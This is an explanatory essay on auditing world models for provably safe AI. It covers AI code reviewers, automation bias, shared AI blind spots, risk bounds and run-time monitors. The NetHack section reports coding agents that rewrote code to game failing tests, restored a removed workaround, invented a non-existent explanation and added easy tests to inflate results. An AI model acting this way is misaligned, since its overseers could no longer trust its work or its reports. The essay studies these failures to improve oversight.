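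AI reviewers have improved a lot since then, so the finding of a small benefit may be out of date. The effect on attention could remain with newer models, because a better tool would still direct people to some places and away from others.

Companies have also tried AI reviewers in everyday work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) followed ten projects in which 238 people had access to one. They marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, and most of those who answered a survey saw a minor improvement in quality. But changes took longer to complete, and developers complained about faulty and irrelevant comments. A resolved comment is weak evidence of a real error, because a developer may make a harmless change just to clear it.

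*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two prototype AI assistants at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One gave the reviewer a finished review at the start, and the other answered the reviewer's questions. Developers generally preferred the finished review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preferences don't show which prototype helped them find more errors.

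*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of AI reviewers working on their own. The test used 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code change entered the project, and people had found the rest later. AI agents reviewed each original change without knowing that it contained a bug.

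| Bugs that Claude Opus 5 found | Caught early by people | Missed by people at first |
|---|---|---|
| In its top finding | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| In its top three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| In its top five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| In its top ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

Across both kinds of bug, Opus 5 found 71.9% within its top five findings, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. Each change took it about ten minutes to review and cost $2.97. People and the agent together would have caught 82.1%, compared with 50% for people alone. The 82.1% comes from combining separate records, since nobody in this test read the agent's findings and decided what to do about them. In practice, a reviewer might dismiss a correct finding, or read less carefully because she expects the agent to catch the bug.

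The agent also did worse on the bugs that people had missed. The two groups of bugs may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that some errors are hard for both people and AI to find. The benchmark also excludes any bug that nobody has found.

On 800 changes from two large private repositories at one company, the agents' success fell by up to 25.5%. In those repositories, only 22.8% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A reviewer of the island model will often face the same situation, because the fact that makes a line wrong is in a vehicle register or in somebody's memory. Agents and people also seem to complement each other, since agents were better at finding severe bugs and people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

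Small changes to the instructions helped. When Yang and colleagues encouraged the agent to explore widely and list everything before ranking it, the detection rate rose by up to 5.8% and the cost by about 10%. Using several agents raised the detection rate by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. However, the benchmark does not count false alarms, and a longer list could contain more of them.

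A world model project that plants errors to test its auditors could use the same tests to measure how much AI reviews help. One group would work without AI, another would see an AI review first, and a third would see it only after recording its own findings. The testers would count the errors found, the false alarms accepted and the hours spent. They should also put some mistakes in the AI reviews, since the average result may not show how badly people do when the AI is wrong.

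### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence, or to stop looking when the machine reports nothing. It affects experts too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

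A reviewer who reads an AI summary of a 2,000-line module may never see the line that contradicts the summary, whereas the radiologists had the whole image in front of them. Developers already approve many AI-written changes with no recorded human review, and a good summary makes this easier to justify.

Explanations do not reliably protect the reviewer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. On the island, three paragraphs about why demand can't exceed 60 might persuade her more than one sentence would, even though both rely on the same old records.

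Training could make this worse. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training language models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators without making the models better at the task. Researchers who re-examined the code in 2025 attributed much of this result to bugs that had made the training unrealistic, and they did not find the effect when they corrected one of the experiments. The original paper is therefore poor evidence of how often this happens, but the incentive it describes is real. A project that keeps whichever audit tool its users rate most highly may also end up with one that is convincing rather than accurate, which is a reason to add planted errors to the user reviews in ARIA's programme.

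The simplest precaution is to have a reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This takes longer, and the developers at WirelessCar would probably have disliked it, since most of them preferred to start from a finished review. A project could require it only for the premises a safety proof depends on and let reviewers start from the AI's review elsewhere.

### When the author and the critic make the same mistake

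An AI critic adds little if it misses whatever the AI author missed. Zietsman (2026) tested this in *The Specification as Quality Gate* with small programs, each containing one planted bug. Claude reviewed each program five times without a specification and found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time.

Claude did less well on programs that broke a professional convention. One program interpolated interest rates between two dates linearly, although bond markets interpolate the logarithm. Claude missed this in all five reviews. Each time, it raised a concern about how the data were sorted and declared the calculation correct.

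Zietsman then gave five more programs to four AI reviewers. One program swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require for jets and for piston aircraft. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed the swap in all five reviews, and Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule. Google's Gemini caught it every time. None of the four reviewers noticed that another program broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Although they come from different companies, Claude and Codex caught the same three bugs and missed the same two.

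These tests are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to illustrate the problem. But a world model would be full of such conventions, and many would be less familiar than aviation rules. In an early run, comments in the code accidentally stated the conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. This suggests that an easy remedy is to give the critic the regulation or the measurements along with the module.

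In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Zietsman summarises another 2025 study, which found that the errors of AI-written checks were tightly clustered while human errors were spread widely. The AI-written tests therefore checked for the mistakes that AI systems tend to make.

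Critics can also favour their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models scored their own summaries higher than those by others, although human judges considered them equally good. An engineer and an AI modeller might submit rival versions of the grid module. A critic built on the same language model as the modeller may prefer the modeller's version even when it is no better.

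Some shared mistakes come from what the critic reads. Yang and colleagues describe agents that were misled by descriptions of code changes or by comments in the code. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and even the best model ran code in only about one turn in ten. A project can hide the author's explanation until the critic has produced its own assessment, and require the critic to test claims by running the world model where it can.

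### Critics that people need not trust

A common reply is that people don't have to trust a critic whose findings they can check. If a critic reports that two hours at a demand of 75 empty the battery, people can confirm it with simple arithmetic, whatever the critic's motives or training. Likewise, if a critic quotes a regulation, a program can confirm the quotation and a person can read the paragraph around it.

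A project can also make its critics more independent by using models from different companies, giving them different sources and hiding each one's conclusions from the others. According to Zietsman, researchers who combined several models' solutions to programming problems did badly when they chose the most popular answer, because the models made the same plausible mistakes. Deliberately choosing among varied answers recovered up to 95% of the benefit that fully independent models would have given. Even varied critics, however, still need an outside reference to find out what the islanders want or how many cars they own.

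Both measures work better when a critic reports an error than when it reports nothing. If it reports nothing about a module, people have no finding to check. The critic may have looked carefully and found no errors, or it may have missed one, stopped early or withheld what it found. A proof can sometimes show that an error is absent, for instance that no course of events in the model empties the battery. For a claim such as "this module leaves out nothing important", people can only estimate how reliable the critic is, by deliberately removing things from modules and counting how many of the omissions it reports.

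### NetHack without reading the code

David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inside of neural networks, has watched AI agents produce more code than anyone could review. In early 2026 he used a swarm of them to translate the computer game NetHack from C into JavaScript. His tests replayed recorded games and compared every random number and every detail on the screen with the original.

Within two weeks the agents had a playable game, but then the number of failing tests stayed at about 18 for three weeks. As Bau recounts in *The Teleport Contest* (2026), the agents decided the measurements were at fault and wrote code to rearrange events until more tests passed. When he asked what the code did, an agent confidently described "sparse boundary frames". He read the code and concluded that no such thing existed. The game was failing to wait properly for the player's input.

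Bau told the agents to remove the workaround. Many tests then failed, because they had been passing for the wrong reason, so the agents put the workaround back. He eventually got it removed, but the idea behind it remained in comments, variable names and function definitions, where later agents continued to find it. The agents also began recording easy new tests, which improved the statistics while three hard ones kept failing. He finally threw away more than 200,000 lines and started again.

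A world model could decay in the same way. Suppose an agent invents a "meter lag" to explain why the island's model doesn't match its meters, and other modules start to correct for it. Each correction would make the model fit the records better, and a reviewer who asked an AI tool about the lag might get a fluent explanation of something that doesn't exist.

In May, Bau opened a contest to translate the newest version of NetHack, which has 442,901 lines. Contestants score points when their program draws the same screens as the original in 88 recorded games, half of them secret. By July, an entry called xeophon ranked first among those written mainly by AI agents. In *Hunting Zombies* (2026), Bau compares it with lockwo, which was in fourth place.

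In one public game, a pony kills a zombie, and two programs, lockwo and xeophon, both draw the scene perfectly. In lockwo, the pony's bite reduces the zombie's health to zero, the zombie dies and the pony grows stronger. In xeophon, special code for a saddled pony rolls the dice, ignores the results and deletes the zombie while it is still at full health, and the pony doesn't grow stronger. Any reviewer who saw this code would reject it, but xeophon had about 130,000 lines after five weeks, which would take one person 650 hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

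Xeophon's score was nearly perfect on the public games and much lower on the secret ones, while lockwo's fell far less. Owen Lockwood, who developed lockwo, had changed the original game to record hidden facts, such as each monster's health and position, after every keystroke. A program compared these with the same facts in his version and reported the first disagreement and where to look in the original code, so his agents could no longer succeed by imitating the screen.

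Bau concludes that when code is too large to read, people should decide which hidden facts must be right, make them visible, and review the instruments that measure them. The contest partly supports this conclusion, but Lockwood's comparison covered only the facts that Lockwood had thought to record, and xeophon still had the higher total score in July.

Another entry shows that accurate behaviour does not make a program readable. According to *The Teleport Coding Challenge*, a contestant called serteal reached a near-perfect score by using a compiler to convert the C code and simulating the original's memory. The result plays well, but it is not the readable JavaScript that the contest is meant to produce. A final phase, which runs until 31 December 2026, therefore alters the original game and penalises contestants for how much of their code they must change to match it.

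The engineers of the island model could build something like Lockwood's comparison. They would record the battery's charge, the turbine's output and the load on each cable every hour, and have a program report where the model first departs from the measurements. This would expose a module that reaches the right total from wrong intermediate values. But Lockwood could run the original NetHack as often as he liked, in any situation, and get the correct answer each time. The engineers can only measure what has already happened on the island, and they can't rerun those hours with a flood added to see what the correct answer would be.

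### Who is auditing

AI help could greatly reduce the number of human reviewers needed. In the earlier example, agents change 200,000 lines a day in 400 patches, and reading everything twice takes 730 people. If an AI reviewer makes about six findings per patch, as Opus 5 did, people receive about 2,500 findings a day. At five minutes each, about 76 full-time reviewers could handle them, and the AI reviews would cost around $1,200 a day.

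Those 76 people would read only what an AI system had selected, so nobody would audit the rest of the model. Even counting its top ten findings, Opus 5 missed 14% of the bugs that people caught early and 31% of those they missed at first.

People can take back some control by setting the rules for what reviewers read. They could require that a person read every premise in a safety proof, every patch that rules something out and every change to a contract, whether or not an AI system finds fault with it. A simple program can apply such rules, so no AI system decides what to leave out.

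Reviewers can also check a random sample of the modules the AI did not flag. Suppose experts read 300 of these at ten hours each, which takes three reviewer-years. If they find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged modules contain a serious error they would have noticed. In a model with 10,000 modules, almost 100 could still have such an error.

The version-control record should therefore show, for each module, whether a person read all of it, only the passages an AI system selected, or none of it. Before relying on a certificate, the island's operator can then look up how many of its premises no person has read.

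## How much doubt remains in a safety proof after review

The island's operator may know which premises people have read, but to decide whether to switch the controller on, she also needs a rough idea of how likely a blackout is. The certificate gives her only part of the answer, because the proof assumes the model is correct.

### Adding doubt about the model to the risk in the proof

Let $p$ be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the model is right. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters to the proof. Then

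$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{right})\,(1-q) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{wrong})\,q \;\le\; p + q$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $q$ is one in 100, the total can be as high as about 1%. If an AI system then spent a month finding a proof that lowers $p$ to one in a billion, the total could still be as high as about 1%, while halving $q$ would lower that maximum to about 0.5%.

This bound assumes that every relevant error in the model leads to harm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works through a milder case. A scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand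 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

When a model's risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the model counts as extra risk, because practically any other value is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that counting doubt only as extra risk is unfair, since a wrong model could also exaggerate the danger.

Serious flaws are common enough in published papers to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research showing that journals had retracted about one in 16,000 biomedical papers. They also cite an estimate from that research that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher still, because journals don't retract every flawed paper.

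Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

$T$ means that the background theory is adequate for the purpose, $M$ that the model built on it is adequate, and $C$ that the calculations are correct. A machine-checked proof brings $P(C)$ very close to 1. Suppose the probabilities for $T$ and $M$ are 0.999 and 0.97, and that $P(C)$ would be 0.99 for calculations by hand. The doubt about the whole argument is then about 4.1% without a checked proof and 3.1% with one. The remaining 3.1% comes from the theory and the model, and only better evidence about the island can reduce it.

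### Doubt that grows with time

The $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ rule of Dalrymple and colleagues is closely related to this bound. If the proof rules out harm completely in the model, $p$ is zero, and

$$q \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For small risks, $q$ is roughly $n\varepsilon$. To keep $q$ below one in 10,000 over a year, the chance that the model fails in any given hour must be below about one in 88 million.

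The rule applies only if $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the model fails in a given hour after holding until then. If $\varepsilon$ is only the overall chance of failure in each hour, failures in different hours may belong to different possible futures, in which case their probabilities add. With an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, the bound on the risk over a year rises from 58% to 88%.

An hourly rate also describes some errors poorly. A storm may break the model's assumptions in any hour, but a wrong demand limit is wrong from the start. The operator would learn little from a quiet summer about whether the limit will hold on a cold evening.

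Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. At the same hourly rate, a one-day certificate carries a risk of 0.24%, but if people merely renew it every day, the risk over the year is still 58%. The shorter period helps only if they use it to look for new evidence, for example by comparing yesterday's demand with the model, and stop the system when something is wrong.

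### Small doubts about many modules

Suppose a proof relies on 2,000 modules, each with a 0.1% chance of still containing a serious error after review. Any one of them is almost certainly fine. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one module contains a serious error is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

To keep $q$ below one in 10,000, the average chance per module has to be about one in 20 million. An expert who has read a module carefully may be able to tell whether it is doubtful or good, but she cannot distinguish a chance of one in 20 million from one in 20,000.

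The 86% would be too high if the errors had a common cause. If the only possible error were a fault in a program that converts units for every module, the modules would be either all correct or all wrong, and $q$ would be 0.1%. A real model would have both shared and independent errors. The target of one in 20 million is sufficient in either case, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual modules.

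Relying on fewer modules helps a great deal. If the proof needed only 100 of them, the chance of at least one serious error would fall to about 10%, and the target would loosen to one in a million per module.

### How many errors extra reviewers remove

The obvious way to reduce these chances is to have more people read each module. Suppose tests with planted errors show that each reviewer finds 40% of them. If the reviewers' misses are independent, three reviewers leave

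$$0.6^3 \approx 22\%$$

of the errors in the model. But some errors may be invisible to everyone, such as a demand limit that agrees with all the available records because the records are too old. If a fifth of the errors are like this and each reviewer finds half of the rest, three reviewers leave

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^3 = 30\%$$

Each reviewer finds 40% of all errors in both situations, so a project team that knew only the average detection rate could not tell them apart.

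| Reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20% |

Suppose that before review, one module in 100 contains a serious error. To lower that rate to one in 20 million, reviewers have to remove all but one error in 200,000. If they miss errors independently, that takes 24 reviewers per module. If a fifth of the errors are invisible to every reviewer, no number of reviewers is enough, because the chance of a serious error never falls below one in 500 per module. Across 2,000 modules, the chance of at least one serious error then stays at about 98%.

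The project can check whether its reviewers share blind spots by measuring how much their findings overlap. Two reviewers would find the same 16% of the planted errors if they were independent, compared with 20% if they share blind spots. The project would need hundreds of planted errors to measure such a small gap reliably. It would also have to plant errors that its own reviewers can't see, which is difficult for people with the same blind spots. Once extra readers stop helping, the money is better spent on another kind of check, such as new meters.

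### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

If experts check 300 random modules and find no serious error, the 95% limit on the share of faulty modules is about 1%, because

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

This limit assumes that reviewers would notice every serious error. If they notice only 40% of them, the limit rises to about 2.5%, or 50 modules out of 2,000. Sampling also can't establish very low error rates. To support a rate of one in 20 million, reviewers would have to check about 60 million modules without finding an error, and the model has only 2,000.

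Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A project can use the same method, capture-recapture, on errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another, working separately, finds 24, of which 12 are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the errors, there are

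$$\frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

errors in total. Together the two reviewers found $30 + 24 - 12 = 42$, so 18 remain unseen.

This estimate uses real errors rather than invented ones, but it is usually too low because some errors are easier to find than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and suggests that few errors are left. If a fifth of the errors are invisible to reviewers, the estimate of 60 covers only the visible ones, so the true total is 75 and 33 remain unseen.

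The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on equations and the other on data, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly every error. Chance also affects the estimate. An overlap of 15 errors would have given a total of 48, and an overlap of nine a total of 80. A high estimate is therefore a better reason to keep reviewing than a low one is to stop.

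People then have to correct the errors they found, and some corrections will be wrong. If one correction in 20 introduces a new serious error, 42 corrections add about two. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. A project should therefore review corrections at least as strictly as the original text.

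### Planners that exploit errors

Many of the remaining errors will do no harm. A wrong demand figure for one household hardly affects the battery, and a mistake in the port module may not affect any plan the controller considers. A plan chosen without regard to the model's errors would probably avoid the dangerous ones.

A planner that looks for the cheapest plan doesn't choose in this way. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that pass verification is actually dangerous, because it depends on an error in the model. Suppose also that these plans are cheaper than the others, as plans that ignore a danger often are. The chance that the planner chooses a dangerous plan then depends on how many passing plans it compares:

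| Passing plans compared | Chance that the cheapest is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

The model and its errors are the same in every row. An audit that justified a low $q$ for a weak planner may therefore be inadequate for a stronger one, even if the model hasn't changed. The planner only has to be good at finding plans that score well on its objective; it doesn't have to detect the model's errors or aim to cause harm.

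Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem in safety specifications. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

One reader of davidad's 2022 plan wrote that a system capable of finding a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem that is supposed to make the policy safe. The plan's main defence is to require that a policy pass under the least favourable of several models, which works if at least one of them represents the harm. If three models each have a 10% chance of missing a particular danger, and their omissions are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. But that chance stays at 10% if all three take their demand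 limit from the same old records.

davidad also expected to have to close some gaps through which an AI system could infer, from the model itself, that the real world must work differently. He thought there would be few of them. That is an intuition, and the reader suggested testing the general approach on a toy example first, which davidad agreed should be possible.

The project can also reduce the pressure to keep searching. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be completely satisfied, so that a system gains nothing by searching further once it has satisfied one. If the planner took the first plan that passed, the risk in the example would be 0.01%. This works only if the planner doesn't tend to propose dangerous plans first. If it learned to produce cheap plans in training, much of the searching may already have happened there.

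### How small a probability evidence can support

Engineers have to show that a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why testing alone can't show this. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Testing to the aircraft standard would therefore take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

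Aircraft makers therefore examine the design as well. If this makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, a period of testing without failure can support a prediction that the system will run without failure for about ten times as long. Ten thousand hours of tests may then justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and those hours help to justify the next period of service. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this works only if future conditions resemble past ones.

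The examination itself leaves some doubt, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, calculate how much it costs. Suppose an expert believes with confidence $1-x$ that a system fails on at most a fraction $y$ of the occasions when people need it. If she says nothing else about her beliefs, the highest probability of failure consistent with them is

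$$x + y - xy$$

This is the $p + q$ bound again, with a small correction because the two possibilities don't overlap. The probability of failure she claims can never be lower than her doubt about the bound she started from. To claim a probability of failure below one in 1,000, she would have to be 99.91% confident that it is below one in 10,000.

Use without failure lowers the estimated chance of failure quickly at first. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. Before the system has run at all, a cautious estimate of its chance of failure per use is about 1%. After 50 uses without failure the estimate drops to 0.057%, and after 1,000 to 0.0504%. It can never go below 0.05%, her original one in 2,000, unless she says more about what she believes, such as how probable it is that the system has no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think giving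 some probability to this can be reasonable for a simple design with formal verification. It is much harder to justify for a model of an epidemic or an economy.

The calculation also assumes that the recorded uses resemble the ones that matter. A thousand uses on ordinary evenings provide little evidence about use during a flood. It assumes, too, that somebody would notice every failure.

Bishop and colleagues describe how British regulators dealt with such doubt at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed the software in the main protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software was that reliable. The station also had a simpler protection system built from hardware, and a review found that the whole plant would be safe enough if the software failed at most once in 1,000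 demands. The regulators accepted that figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence. The island's operator could similarly install a second safeguard and set a lower reliability requirement for the world model.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of a controller and its safeguard gives the probability that both fail together only if their failures are independent. In that case, if each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million times. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to establish this independence, because some situations are hard for every system. For example, a storm that cuts the power lines might also disable the safeguard.

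Debugging brings smaller improvements the longer it continues. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that making the average time between failures 3.6 times as long took almost 12 times as much testing. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An audit would probably follow the same pattern, with reviewers finding the conspicuous errors first and spending more and more time on each later one.

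Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that these claims would often still be several orders of magnitude too weak for some real applications. They recall this conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a restatement written 20 years later.

Scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledges in a talk on what he calls inevitable doubt. A system can be much safer than anyone can prove in advance. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that tests before use can't establish the reliability that avionics needs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect. Airlines report incidents, investigators look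 for the cause, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type.

The operator of a power grid could learn from small failures in this way, but this would not work for an AI system whose first serious failure is a global catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest that claims about existential risk might need a failure rate as low as one in a trillion. If 2,000 modules had to meet that standard together, each could fail at a rate of at most one in two quadrillion.

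### Run-time monitoring as a backstop

If review leaves errors in the model, a run-time monitor may still catch their effects and hand control to a backup. It prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

On a windless evening with demand at 75, the island's battery loses 25 megawatt-hours an hour, so a charge of 40 megawatt-hours lasts 96 minutes. If the meters report once an hour, the operator has 36 minutes left after the first report. That is enough time to disconnect the cold store, but not to start an old generator that needs an hour to warm up. With a charge of only 20 megawatt-hours, the battery would be empty before the first report.

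More frequent readings help, as long as the monitor doesn't raise too many false alarms. Suppose it checks demand every hour and sounds an alarm whenever demand leaves a range meant to contain it 95% of the time. Even if the model were perfect, the alarm would sound about 438 times a year, and the operator would soon ignore it. With a range wide enough that demand leaves it only once in 10,000 hours, she would get less than one false alarm a year on average, but the monitor would miss many small departures from the model that might have given her early warning.

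The monitor may also share the model's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They describe a March 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never determined where she was going. The sensors had supplied the data in time, but the car had no stable description of the road to check its actions against.

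Simple safeguards avoid this by depending on very little of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that has to stay inside a fixed area. A conventional navigation system can check its position and turn it back without using AI. The island could have a switch that disconnects the least essential users whenever the battery falls to 15, whatever the cause. The switch would work even if nobody had thought of electric cars, but it wouldn't help the hospital if a power line fell, because the battery would still be full.

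Some systems can't be safely switched off. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so such a system needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup can have a more modest specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the world. In Ammann's thesis for Dalrymple's programme, a main controller, a monitor and a backup would receive one certificate for their combined behaviour. People also have to audit that certificate's premises, such as how fast the monitor reacts.

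A monitor can also detect early signs of trouble. A self-driving car should never hit a pedestrian, and its makers may add a stricter rule that it must stay a metre away. Breaches of that rule reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. On the island, engineers could investigate every evening when the battery fell below 20, even if the lights stayed on.

A person who has to interpret an alarm may misunderstand the situation. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. On earlier versions of the aircraft, which the pilots knew well, smoke in the cabin would have pointed to the right engine. The pilots shut down the right engine, although several instruments correctly showed a fault in the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

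If the monitor and backup prevent harm in a share $m$ of the cases in which the model fails, the bound becomes

$$p + (1-m)\,q$$

With $q$ at 1% and $m$ at 90%, the model adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. But the project can measure $m$ only on the kinds of failure it has seen or staged, and for some harms $m$ is close to zero. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose using an AI system to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If its model wrongly treats a dangerous sequence as harmless and a laboratory makes it, the first sign of the error may be a sick patient weeks later. A strong planner also lowers $m$, because the most efficient plans tend to shift harm to things that the model leaves out, which the monitor doesn't watch either.

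### Whether audit can bear the weight

The methods above can partly test davidad's expectation that a false hypothesis would become apparent before deployment. A project could decide in advance not to deploy if its reviewers find too few planted errors, if capture-recapture suggests that many errors remain, or if the model's forecasts fail. These checks would expose a poor audit, but not errors that no reviewer can see and that don't show up in the data, which a strong planner may find.

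A commenter on the plan asked whether people should instead find ways to trust AI systems without vetting every change to a world model, and suggested toy problems that capture what people care about or automated tools that give a broad overview of what happens inside an AI system. davidad agreed that he would prefer to trust AI systems as something like virtuous moral agents. But he feared that such methods would not be ready before someone built artificial general intelligence, so he wanted a plan that needed less insight into an AI system's values. His argument gives no reason to think that the audit would be ready sooner than those methods.

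Others doubt that there will be an adequate model to audit. A reviewer looking back at the plan disagreed with its assumptions that people could build a good enough simulation, particularly given the limits on computing, and prove the relevant properties. The reviewer didn't expect the approach to produce even a provably safe factory that builds robots, which seemed a minimum for a useful system. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry made a similar point about the lowest level of the model. Simulating a one-nanometre cube of material could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and researchers still could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor.

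Coarser models avoid some of this work, since a proof about a factory may need only a temperature limit and no quantum chemistry. But a model coarse enough to compute may allow so many accidents that no useful plan passes. The same reviewer wanted small prototypes to settle the question early. Someone who had explained the plan in 2023 later named the lack of prototypes as their main concern. ARIA has since asked for self-contained examples in settings such as video games. Success there would show that the parts work together, though a game's rules are known exactly, unlike those of an island.

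Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They don't think engineers can yet understand AI components well enough to rule out faults, so they would surround those components with simpler safeguards. These safeguards reduce how much anyone has to trust the AI, and supporters of guaranteed safe AI also want them. But except in simple cases like the aircraft that must stay in one area, a safeguard needs some description of its surroundings, and somebody has to check that description.

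Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that proofs can take uncertainty about the model into account. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. The second argument doesn't show that people could audit such a model or that it would be accurate enough for a safety proof. An AI system may predict the world well with a model that no person can read. It can also correct its course as it goes, and a harmful plan has to work only once, whereas a safety proof needs a model that is right about every plan the system might choose.

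Their most general reply is that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A company that relies on tests also assumes, for example, that the future will resemble the tests, so it has its own $q$ and may never have written down where it comes from. That is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't make $q$ small. The island's operator can compare a 1% risk of blackout with her record under the old controller and decide that it is an improvement. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system that could cause a global catastrophe has no such record, and a 1% risk may be unacceptable even if every other method is worse.
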